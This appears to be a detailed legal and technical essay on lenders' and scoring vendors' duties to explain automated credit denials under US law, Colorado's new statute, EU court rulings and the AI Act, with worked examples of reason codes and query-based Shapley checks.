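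An applicant can win punitive damages without proving the amount of a loss, but the court must consider how often the lender failed to comply and whether it did so intentionally. In a class action, the total can't exceed $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. If a lender worth $40 million sent 80,000 false letters, it would owe at most $400,000 in punitive damages, or $5 per applicant. This cap does little to deter a large lender, although the legal fees could be much higher.

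The FCRA adds little for an applicant whose lender got the reasons wrong. A lender isn't liable for violating the law's notice rules if it kept reasonable procedures to comply with them. In *Perry v. First National Bank* (2006), a federal appeals court held that consumers can't sue over those rules, so only public officials could enforce them.

Government enforcement is a larger threat to many lenders because officials can act without finding an applicant who lost money. The Earnest settlement is one example.

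### Other routes to the vendor

If the vendor isn't a creditor, there are three other ways to hold it responsible.

| Route | Who could bring the claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Service provider under the Consumer Financial Protection Act | The CFPB and state officials | Applicants can't sue |
| Consumer reporting agency under the FCRA | Applicants and officials | The vendor may only be supplying software |
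| Breach of contract | The lender | The lender must show that the codes were wrong |

The Consumer Financial Protection Act, the 2010 law that created the CFPB, forbids service providers to engage in unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Service providers are companies that provide a "material service" in connection with a consumer financial product, including those that help design, operate or maintain it. A company whose model scores every application fits that description. The Act also forbids anyone to knowingly or recklessly give substantial assistance to a lender engaged in such practices.

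A vendor that knew its codes were wrong and kept supplying them would face serious legal risk under either rule. Liability is less clear if the vendor never checked the codes. Deception doesn't require intent, so an enforcer could argue that the codes misled applicants anyway. The vendor would reply that it sent the codes to a bank, which wrote the letters.

The second route is to treat the vendor as a consumer reporting agency, the FCRA's term for companies such as credit bureaus. The definition covers a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers in order to provide reports to others. An agency must follow reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of its reports, show people their files, and investigate disputes. Ruth's bank would also have to name the vendor in its letter.

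The closest precedent is a mortgage case that favors vendors. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), a couple sued Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, because its software had wrongly treated their earlier sale of a home as a foreclosure. Lenders used the software to check whether Fannie Mae would buy a loan. A federal appeals court held that Fannie Mae wasn't a consumer reporting agency, because it supplied a tool and the lenders used it to evaluate the borrowers.

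Ruth's vendor could rely on that ruling, especially if the bank ran the model on its own computers. The vendor's position is weaker if it hosts the model, receives Ruth's file and returns a score. Its position is weaker still if it adds information about Ruth from its other customers, because it is then assembling data as well as processing what the bank sent.

Job applicants are making a similar argument against Eightfold, whose software rates candidates for employers. Their lawsuit, filed in California in January 2026, alleges that the ratings are consumer reports and that Eightfold failed to give applicants the notices and the chance to dispute errors that the FCRA requires. Eightfold denies wrongdoing, and the filing alone does not establish that the argument is correct. But the FCRA covers reports for both employment and credit, so a ruling on what counts as evaluating people would bear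 on credit vendors more directly than *Mobley* or *SafeRent* does.

A vendor that willfully violated the FCRA would owe damages of $100 to $1,000 per person, with no cap for a class. For 80,000 people, the minimum would be $8 million, compared with the $400,000 limit on punitive damages against the lender in the ECOA example. But under *Safeco Insurance v. Burr* (2007), a violation isn't willful if the company followed a reasonable but mistaken reading of the FCRA. A software vendor could cite *Zabriskie* to show that its reading was reasonable.

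Even if Ruth's vendor is a consumer reporting agency, a wrong reason code may not make its report inaccurate. For example, the code might cite "recent inquiries" that do appear in her record but didn't lower her score. A court would have to decide whether the duty of accuracy covers that kind of error.

The third route is the contract between the bank and the vendor. The bank could ask for a warranty that the codes are accurate and an indemnity (a promise to cover the bank's losses if they aren't). Neither would change what the bank owes Ruth, and a cap on the vendor's liability could leave the bank with most of the cost. If the bank pays $90,000 a year for the model and the contract limits its claims to one year's fees, it would recover at most $90,000 of a $400,000 award. It would also need evidence that the codes were wrong, which is hard to get without the right to test the model.

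### Colorado's law

Colorado has gone further than the federal government in giving vendors duties of their own. Its legislature passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new law drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments but retains duties to disclose information and keep records. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, in lending, employment, housing and several other fields.

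The law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring applicants. The score in Ruth's case would easily qualify. The law calls the company using the technology (here, the bank) the "deployer" and the company supplying it (the vendor) the "developer".

| What the lender must provide | What the vendor must provide to the lender |
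|---|---|
| Notice that it uses automated technology, which can be a prominent public posting | Intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data |
| Within 30 days of a refusal, a plain description of the decision and the technology's role in it | Information the lender reasonably needs for its disclosures |
| A way to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used | Notice of material updates |
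| An explanation of the rights to correct data and seek human review | Instructions for use, monitoring and human review |

An applicant in Ruth's position could find out which vendor scored her and which version of the model it used, if the vendor had given the bank this information. Federal law generally doesn't entitle her to either fact. Colorado's statute lets the customer learn the types and sources of data, and entitles her to instructions for requesting and correcting the data itself. This is a little less direct than the requirement Crosman (2026) described in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, which was that banks will have to show customers all the data AI used to deny them a loan.

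The right to human review could also help lenders learn more about the models they buy. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the score and must not simply defer to it. A bank that receives only unexplained codes would struggle to offer such a review. But the bank has to offer one only where it is "commercially reasonable", and the law doesn't require anyone to give the reviewer source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

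Colorado's statute doesn't expressly require companies to give the principal reasons for a refusal. The first formal draft of the state's rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required companies to give specific and accurate principal reasons. Under that August draft, a company that couldn't accurately explain its reasons would violate the law. The CFPB took a similar position in its withdrawn circular on complex models.

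Lenders would be largely exempt from this part of the draft when they deny credit. A lender that sent a notice complying with ECOA would only have to add the information about the system, the data and the applicant's rights. The state would in effect leave the accuracy of reasons for credit denials to federal law. The requirement would matter more for decisions that don't need an ECOA notice. In the draft's example, a bank that uses a model to send a delinquent card account to a debt collector has to tell the customer that it relied on an inference about repayment drawn from her location, credit score and payment history.

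The department revised the draft in October and has since adopted final rules, so the August wording isn't necessarily the law. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the adopted rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company can decline a request for human review.

The August draft was also more specific about vendors, advising them to include, "as appropriate", instructions for working out the main factors behind a particular output. A vendor could withhold only trade secrets and legally protected information, and had to cite its legal authority for doing so and still provide enough information to meet its statutory duties. This would be better for Ruth's bank than most federal guidance, because the duty falls on the vendor and doesn't depend on the bank's bargaining power.

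Colorado's law may still leave a gap. The vendor must supply what the lender needs for Colorado's disclosures, but federal law requires the reasons in a denial letter, so a vendor could argue that it doesn't have to help with those. The lender could answer that Colorado requires it to describe the technology's role in the decision, and that it can't do so properly without knowing what drove the score.

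The new statute has no exemption for banks. The 2024 law treated a bank as compliant if its supervisors applied substantially equivalent standards to its AI systems. The new statute keeps special treatment for insurers and many health-care companies, but gives lenders only a way to avoid duplicate notices. National banks might still argue that federal banking law overrides parts of it.

According to ArentFox Schiff, only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Ruth couldn't sue under the law herself. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it is knowing or repeated.

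Business groups, including some from banking, told Colorado that its proposed rules could conflict with existing laws and left too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules are published. The attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that the promise wouldn't bind future enforcement. Consumer groups, including the privacy organization EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

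Colorado also divides liability between lenders and vendors, but only in discrimination cases. If an applicant sues under the state's discrimination laws, the court decides each company's share of the fault. The vendor is liable only if the lender used the product as the vendor intended, advertised or agreed. The law voids contract terms that would make one company pay damages for the other's discriminatory conduct, though either can still buy insurance. None of this applies to a claim that a notice gave the wrong reason, so a lender and vendor in Colorado can still decide by contract who pays for that.

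### Whether vendors should share liability

One reason to leave liability with the lender is that the applicant may never learn that a vendor was involved. Ruth applied to a bank and received a letter from it. If the bank could answer her claim by blaming the vendor, she would have to sue a company she didn't choose over a model she can't see. Another reason is that the bank can refuse to buy a model with unreliable codes, and it would have less reason to test the codes if it could pass on its liability.

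Shared liability could also penalize vendors for lenders' mistakes. A vendor might return the right code, but the lender might print the wrong phrase for it or keep using an old code table after the vendor sent a new one. A vendor that expected to pay for such errors might raise its prices or stop selling to small lenders.

The vendor can usually prevent errors at the lowest cost, because it can fix a fault once for all its customers, while each customer would have to discover it separately. Making only the lender liable works well when the lender can pressure the vendor to prevent errors, but many credit unions and other small lenders probably can't.

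Colorado's approach to discrimination claims divides fault according to what each party did, but it would be hard to apply to denial letters. A court would need to know whether the error was in the model, the codes or the template, and establishing that could cost far more than a single applicant's claim is worth. The applicant might also recover less if the court assigned part of the fault to a vendor she hadn't sued or that had gone out of business.

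A better arrangement would keep the lender fully liable to the applicant and give it a claim against the vendor for errors in the codes. Ruth would sue only the bank, which could then argue with the vendor about what caused the error. Lenders can already try to negotiate an indemnity that does this. A law that guaranteed the claim and stopped vendors from capping it at a trivial amount would mainly help lenders too small to negotiate.

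## European rulings on score providers and trade secrets

US law is unclear on whether a vendor owes a refused applicant any explanation, but two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have made the company that calculates a score answerable to the person it scores, at least when lenders rely heavily on the result. Both rulings interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which places most of its duties on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use someone's personal data.

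Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

Lawyers usually refer to the first case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), as *SCHUFA*, after the German credit bureau. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in general terms. It refused to disclose the factors or their weights, which it considered trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

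If that last argument had succeeded, OQ might not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA wouldn't have owed her one, because it wouldn't have counted as making a decision. The lender, like Ruth's bank, couldn't have given her one because, as the CJEU observed, a lender in this position generally doesn't have the information.

The EU Court of Justice held on December 7, 2023 that a credit bureau's automated score is an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, continue or end a contract. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability of repayment. It also held that the score significantly affected applicants, because the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor.

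The ruling affects more than explanations because Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by a law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The German court doubted that Germany's law on scoring could authorize what SCHUFA did, and the CJEU left that question for the German court to decide.

The CJEU didn't say how much reliance counts as strong. Suppose again that Ruth's bank refuses everyone who scores below 130 and sends scores from 130 to 150 to an underwriter. Her score of 100 would surely qualify as a decision. If she had scored 140 and the underwriter had refused her after reading her file, the vendor could argue that the bank hadn't drawn strongly on the score.

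The ruling also may not apply to every vendor. SCHUFA keeps its own records on consumers and sells scores to many customers, so it is a controller. A vendor that runs a model only on the bank's instructions might be a "processor" under the GDPR. The bank would then be the controller and would owe Ruth the explanation, even though it can't inspect the model. American vendors make a similar argument that they supply only a tool.

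### Dun & Bradstreet and the €10 phone contract

The second case concerned a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. The operator turned down a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her creditworthiness insufficient. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score and other information it sent her, however, indicated very good credit.

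The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to tell CK more. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected the rest. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled against the company, and that decision became final. The company still disclosed nothing further. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to act because it thought the company had done enough.

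CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to decide what the company had to disclose. The required information included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So she could check these, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

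The CJEU didn't adopt this list, but it ruled on February 27, 2025 that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and complexity doesn't excuse the company from giving one. The CFPB took the same position on complexity in a circular it later withdrew, but the CJEU's interpretation binds courts throughout the EU.

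*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that scholars had long disputed whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The phrase about explaining "the decision reached" appears only in a recital, part of the law's introduction, which isn't binding by itself. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam and a federal court in Austria had required only the general weights that a model gives its factors across all cases, although applicants wanted more personal explanations. The CJEU found "a genuine right to an explanation" that covers both how the mechanism works and the result in the person's own case, so general weights alone are unlikely to be enough.

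### Why a formula is not an explanation

The CJEU held that a company can't satisfy this duty by merely handing over a complex mathematical formula, or by describing every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible. A formula can be completely accurate and still fail. Suppose Ruth's vendor used this invented one, where *p* is her probability of default:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-3.2+0.025u+0.9d-0.3j$$

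Here *u* is Ruth's card balances as a percentage of her limits, *d* is her number of late payments and *j* is her years in the job. Her balances are at 82 percent, she has one late payment and she has been in the job for eight months, so the right-hand side is −0.45 and her risk of default is about 39 percent. If the bank refuses anyone above 25 percent, the formula contains everything needed to explain why it refused her. But she would have to know what a logarithm is, find out which values the vendor used and work out the consequences herself, which would be far harder for a model with hundreds of inputs.

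The CJEU suggested that a company might instead tell the person how much a change in her data would have affected the result. Ruth's letter could say that the bank would have approved her if her balances had been 56 percent of her limits instead of 82. She could understand this without mathematics, and it would reveal very little of the formula.

Telling the applicant about one change that would have led to approval also doesn't give her all the reasons for the denial. Without the late payment, her risk would have been about 21 percent, and the bank would have approved her in that case too. The vendor could truthfully mention either change and leave out the other. The court said only that the Vienna court could find this kind of statement sufficient, and a company that relied on a single example might not have described the principles it actually applied.

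The Vienna court had also asked whether CK was entitled to enough information to check that the explanation was true. There were clear signs that the company's account was false. The CJEU said that CK could use her general right of access to check her personal data and to obtain the profile behind the refusal. The company also had to explain why the actual result differed from the favorable one it had sent her. But the ruling doesn't give applicants a set of other people's scores, or any other test of whether the explanation matches the model. An applicant given a plausible explanation would find it much harder than CK did to show that something was wrong.

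### Who decides what is secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule, because a data protection authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person requesting it may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but the person shouldn't be left with nothing at all.

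Having a data protection authority decide what must be disclosed takes that decision away from the company that benefits from secrecy, without making its formula public. The authority's officials have a duty of professional secrecy, and the authority can demand the information it needs from processors as well as controllers. A vendor therefore couldn't avoid an inquiry by showing that it acted only on a bank's instructions.

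The procedure is slow, however. More than five years passed between CK's victory in Austria and the CJEU's ruling, and her case still had to go back to the court in Vienna. Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long. Future cases should be quicker because the main legal question is settled, but each dispute over secrecy still needs an official or judge who can understand the model.

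### The new consumer credit directive

A newer law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), deals specifically with loans and puts the duty to explain on the lender. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask the creditor for a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever its assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its significance for the decision. She can also give her view and ask the creditor to review the assessment and the decision.

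The directive's "involves" sets a lower threshold than the GDPR's "solely". If an underwriter refused Ruth after considering her score and other factors, Article 22 might not apply, but the directive would. The creditor must tell every rejected applicant about the refusal without delay. If it used automated processing, the notice must also explain the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. The notice doesn't have to include the reasons, so Ruth would have to request them.

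EU member states had until November 20, 2025 to adopt national laws implementing the directive and had to apply them from November 20, 2026. KSV1870's *Verbraucherkreditgesetz 2026* (2026), a statement by an Austrian creditors' association, says that Austria's law took effect on the latter date and also covers small loans, interest-free credit and "buy now, pay later" plans. Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*, a German consumer guide, gives the same date for Germany. The rules are only weeks old, so there is hardly any practice to judge them by.

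The directive solves one problem that SCHUFA left open, because the consumer can go straight to the company that refused her. But it puts the duty to explain on a company that usually lacks the information to do so, as the CJEU recognized, and Article 18 doesn't require the score provider to help. If Ruth's bank were in Europe, it could owe her an explanation of the logic even though its vendor sent it only a score and two codes.

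### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, should eventually help with this. It classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. It distinguishes the "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the "deployer", which uses it. In Ruth's case, the vendor would be the provider and the bank the deployer.

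Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. If a person affected by a decision asks, Article 86 requires the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that providers supply "explanation cards" under Article 13, which deployers could use to write the explanations required by Article 86.

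Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring at all, since the directive already gives consumers that right. This is probably correct for most loans, but may not be for other uses of a credit score. A monthly phone contract like CK's is probably not a credit agreement under the directive. If an employee had weighed her score against other information before refusing her, the GDPR right might not have applied either, and Article 86 could have entitled her to an explanation.

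Applicants do not yet benefit from the AI Act's duties for high-risk credit-scoring systems. These were due to apply from August 2026, but in July an amending law, part of the digital omnibus package, postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In practice, this also postpones Article 86. Until then, European lenders will have to explain automated assessments without a right under the AI Act to the vendor's help.

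In another part of the omnibus, the European Commission proposes rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on October 21, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations with the Parliament and Commission would follow. Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) describes a trade union institute's study arguing that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have requested access to their data to defend their rights at work, and an applicant in CK's position depends on the same kind of request. The current Article 22 and both rulings stand until the negotiators agree on a text.

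### Whether technical explanations are enough

The CJEU said the main purpose of an explanation is to let people state their view and contest the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual technical methods do little for this purpose. They distinguish contesting a decision the applicant thinks was wrong from "recourse", where she accepts the decision and wants to know what to change.

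Their argument starts from how a lender can go wrong by its own standards. Let *p(x)* be the true probability that an applicant with features *x* will repay, and suppose the lender wants to approve everyone whose probability exceeds a threshold *τ*. It doesn't know *p* and may have recorded the features incorrectly. So it approves her if

$$\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau$$

where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* is the recorded data. A refusal is mistaken if the correct probability and correct data would have put her above the threshold.

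A counterfactual describes how the model treats a slightly different applicant. Suppose Ruth is refused a loan, and an explanation shows that asking for a larger one would have improved her chances. This is odd enough to suggest that the model is wrong about some similar applicants, but it may still be right about her. Freiesleben and colleagues reach the same conclusion about LIME and about Anchors, a method that looks for conditions sufficient to produce a decision. They propose three other kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a refusal. The examples below are invented and assume that Ruth's bank requires a 90 percent chance of repayment and that its model gives her 86 percent.

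| Evidence | Example | Why the bank should reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect data | She has six years in her job, not eight months, and the corrected estimate is 93% | By its own rule, the bank should have approved her |
| Conflicting models | Other models with equally good support give her 92% and 94% | The refusal depends on which model the vendor happened to choose |
| Neglected evidence | She has savings that cover the loan, which the model didn't consider | A fact outside the model overrides its estimate |

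Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence. This is clearest for incorrect data, since the GDPR lets people see and correct their records. An applicant also knows about her own savings, but she could not find out what equally good models would predict, and her bank may not know either. The vendor could build and compare such models, though doing so might reveal how arbitrary its choice was.

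The criticism of counterfactuals is a little too harsh when applied to credit. If the bank tells Ruth that it would have approved her with five years in her job, and she has been there for six, she learns that its data are wrong and where to look for the error, even though the counterfactual doesn't prove it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) sets a higher standard, defining contestability as giving a person enough information to support a demand that a decision be revoked.

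Górski objects to technical explanations for another reason, which is that a company can comply on paper by giving a consumer weights or scores she can't use. He calls such explanations a "regulatory fiction." He would also require a justification, meaning an argument that connects the facts of her case to the relevant legal and contractual rules. He compares a bank to a judge who consults an expert. The judge may nearly always follow the expert's opinion, but "the expert decided" would be inadequate as the only reason for a judgment. He thinks "the model decided" is equally inadequate as a bank's only reason for its decision.

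A justification could explain to Ruth why time in a job is a fair thing to consider, which American notices don't have to do. But a bank can write a good justification for a refusal whatever caused it. Górski separates how a decision came about from the reasons that can support it, and suggests that language models could draft those reasons. A bank might then cite Ruth's debts to justify a refusal when the model had penalized her neighborhood. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" rules this out, so a justification can only supplement an accurate account of the model. Górski's evidence that people struggle with technical explanations comes largely from lawyers, some working on tax, rather than from refused borrowers.

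The literature may not help lenders much with these duties. A systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

### How Europe and the United States differ

| | ECOA | GDPR after the two rulings | EU credit directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the explanation | The creditor | The controller, which may be the score provider | The creditor |
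| What triggers the duty | A refusal or other adverse action | A solely automated decision, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | An assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
| Whether the applicant must ask | Only if the lender chose to send notice of the right instead of reasons | Yes, for an account of her own result | Yes |
| What it must contain | The specific principal reasons | The procedure and principles actually applied | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects |
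| Trade secrets | No exception to the duty to give reasons | An authority or court weighs them | Article 18 has no rule on them |

An American lender that used a credit report must state that the bureau didn't make the decision. In Europe, SCHUFA said much the same to OQ, but the CJEU rejected the argument. European applicants may therefore be able to question the company that produced the score, while American applicants usually have to rely on the lender's account.

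American law is better at getting some explanation to everyone, because every refused applicant receives either reasons or an offer of them. In Europe an applicant has to request an explanation, and may then get a general description of the process that omits the factors that mattered most to her refusal. But a European explanation should say more about how her data affected the decision. The CJEU's press release on the second ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says people must be able to understand which data the company used "and how they have been used". The phrase "length of employment" alone, which the CFPB's comments allow, would probably not meet that standard.

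Trade secrecy matters less in American notices because naming two factors reveals little about a model. It does more harm earlier, when a bank asks how the vendor chose those factors and the vendor declines to answer. No court or agency routinely weighs that refusal, so the outcome depends on the contract, or in Colorado partly on the state's new law. American courts have also tolerated secrecy outside lending. Górski cites *Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about software that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. The courts accepted a proprietary method there because the decision also had separate grounds, which a lender lacks when it refuses someone on a score alone.

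The European procedure for trade secrets was designed for disputes between an individual and a company that holds her data. It doesn't entitle a bank to inspect its vendor's model. A European regulator could examine the formula behind Ruth's score and order the vendor to explain it to her, but the bank would still have to answer her request under the directive using only what the vendor had agreed to share.

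## What access to the model an accurate explanation needs

When a bank has to explain credit denials using only what its vendor agrees to share, how much access it needs to ask for depends on which mistakes it wants to catch. The table lists the options from least access to most.

| What the bank has | Mistakes it can catch | Mistakes it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| The score | A refusal of someone who passed the cutoff | Any wrong reason |
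| The score and reason codes | A code that contradicts the applicant's record, or the wrong phrase for a code | A reason that is true of the applicant but didn't lower her score |
| Query access | A cited factor that had no effect on her score, or that helped her | Reasons that come from comparing her with the wrong applicants |
| Query access, suitable references and the cutoff | Reasons in the wrong order, or a missing principal reason | A test model that differs from the one that scored her, or data the vendor added itself |
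| The model, its documentation and its logs | All of these, even months after the decision | Errors in the credit file |

Ruth's bank has only the score and the codes. Query access would help most, because the bank could then test a code instead of just comparing it with her record. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit of any AI system needs at least query access. Queries produce concrete evidence about the particular system, work on any kind of model and carry less risk for the model's owner than stronger forms of access.

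### Reason codes and the lender's cutoff

Most consumers know reason codes from their ordinary credit scores, where the codes have little to do with any lender's decision. Scoring models always return reason codes unless the score is perfect, according to VantageScore's *Did You Know*. On a high score, the codes generally show where someone just missed the maximum points, according to myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?* An article on the consumer site Credit.com, *credit score reason codes*, shows the calculation, which subtracts a person's points on each factor from the maximum and ranks the differences.

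This method suits a company that sells one score to many lenders, because it doesn't require a cutoff. Cutoffs vary by lender, according to a guide to FICO scores from the bank Ally. But a denial letter has to explain why a lender refused someone, and this method explains only why their score isn't perfect.

A vendor can also use the wrong cutoff. Suppose Ruth's vendor set up the reason codes for another lender that buys the same scorecard but has a cutoff of 180. People who barely reach 180 have better payment records and lower balances than people who barely reach 130. The table shows how many points Ruth falls short under each standard, again with invented figures.

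| Factor | Average just above 130 | Average just above 180 | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 5 | 23 | 25 |
| Card balances | 18 | 35 | 45 |
| Time in job | 14 | 17 | 35 |
| Recent inquiries | −5 | 7 | 15 |

With her own bank's cutoff, Ruth's two reasons are her balances and her job. With the other lender's cutoff, her payment record replaces her job, even though one late payment barely separates her from people her bank approved. Comparing Ruth with all applicants, which the CFPB's comments also allow, happens to give the same reasons as the other lender's cutoff, so the letter might still comply. But the bank wouldn't know that, and the next applicant's reasons might not match those from either method in the comments.

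Measuring from the maximum gives the same two reasons as measuring from her bank's cutoff. But a letter that listed four reasons using the maximum would include her recent inquiries, even though she did better on them than people who barely passed.

The comments allow a lender to calculate the averages while it develops a scoring system or while it uses one, so a vendor can prepare them in advance. But to compare Ruth with people who barely passed, the vendor has to know the bank's cutoff and when it changes. If the bank raises the cutoff from 130 to 150, the old averages no longer describe the people who barely pass.

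The bank can easily prevent this fault by telling the vendor its cutoff, reporting every change to it, and asking which applicants the codes use for comparison. A vendor that doesn't want to maintain separate averages for each customer's cutoff can use the average for all applicants instead.

### What it costs to compute the reasons by query

With query access, the bank can start by changing one cited factor to the value of an applicant who barely passed and scoring the edited application. If the score doesn't change, the reason code is suspect but not necessarily wrong, because a penalty that applies when either of two factors is bad will remain if only one of them improves. So the bank should also change the cited factors together. A letter with two reasons therefore requires three calls to the model, one for each factor and one for both.

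The test needs an interface that accepts edited data. If the vendor's system takes an applicant's name and fetches her credit file itself, the bank can change her form but not her file. In Ruth's case, the bank could test the effect of her time in her job, but not of her balances, late payment or inquiries.

To find out whether the vendor ranked the reasons correctly, the bank has to compute the ranking itself. Baseline Shapley, which averages each factor's effect over all the orders in which the factors could change, needs a score for every possible mixture of Ruth and a reference. If the model has 10 factors, each can come from either person, which makes 2¹⁰ or 1,024 combinations. With 100 references, one refusal takes

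$$100\times 2^{10}=102{,}400$$

calls. The bank can save 99 of them, because Ruth's own application is one of the combinations for every reference and needs scoring only once.

Suppose the vendor charges five cents a call and allows 20 calls a second. Explaining Ruth's refusal would take almost an hour and a half and cost about $5,100, which is more than she asked to borrow. If the bank could run the model on its own computers, the same calculation would probably take seconds.

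Each additional factor doubles the number of calls, so 20 factors would take more than 100 million. Grouping inputs therefore saves many more calls than dropping a few references. Sudjianto and Burakov used six groups and 50 references. Six groups have 64 combinations per reference, which makes 3,200 calls in total. At the same price, those calls would cost $160.

The bank can also estimate the shares by sampling. In each run, it picks a reference and an order of the factors at random, then changes the reference's values to Ruth's one at a time in that order and records how much each change moves the score. With 10 factors, a run takes 10 calls, because the bank already has Ruth's score. 200 runs take 2,000 calls and cost $100.

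The result has a margin of error. Suppose the difference between two factors' effects varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.7 on the log-odds scale. After 200 runs, the 95 percent margin of error on the average difference is

$$1.96\times\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{200}}\approx 0.10$$

That is enough to rank two factors whose average effects differ by 0.3. If they differ by 0.05, the bank needs about 750 runs. A near tie matters only when it decides which factor is the last one listed in the letter, since a letter that names both factors is accurate in either order. The bank should still save its random choices, or it may get a different last reason when it repeats the calculation.

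Sampling makes regular checks affordable. Checking a random sample of 150 letters would take 300,000 calls and cost $15,000.

For a model built from decision trees, anyone who has the model itself can get exact shares without scoring all the combinations. In a tree at most four questions deep, each end point depends on at most four answers. Software can work out which of those answers an application must take from Ruth and which from the reference to reach that end point. A formula then gives each factor's share. Since the model's log-odds score is the sum of its trees' outputs, the software can treat each tree separately and add up the results.

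The best-known method of this kind is TreeSHAP. It has one mode that compares an applicant with chosen references and another that uses no references, so a bank needs to know which mode was used.

The usefulness of query access also depends on what the vendor returns. Many vendors return scores on their own scale, but this needn't be a problem. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, multiplying every log-odds score by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which factor ranks first for a given set of references. Rounding can be a bigger problem. If the interface returns only "approve" or "refuse", the bank can tell when a change reverses the decision but not when one nearly does.

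### Checking an explanation from outside

Ruth can't query the model. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proved that someone in her position can't verify a single explanation. It compares the company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color but gives them another reason.

The proof shows how a company can deceive an applicant about why she was refused. Suppose the real model refuses her partly because of her age, and the company wants to hide this. The company builds a second model that ignores age but also refuses her, and then explains that model instead. The explanation is consistent with her record and the refusal, and it accurately describes the second model, but the company didn't use that model to decide. Such a model is easy to find, because half of all possible yes-or-no models that ignore age agree with the real decision about any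 one person. If the real model is a decision tree, the company can delete the questions about age and keep the branches she followed.

A company might do this because using the factor is illegal. Le Merrer and Trédan also mention business secrecy, bad publicity and the fear that people will game the factor. These motives could apply to an honest lender's vendor.

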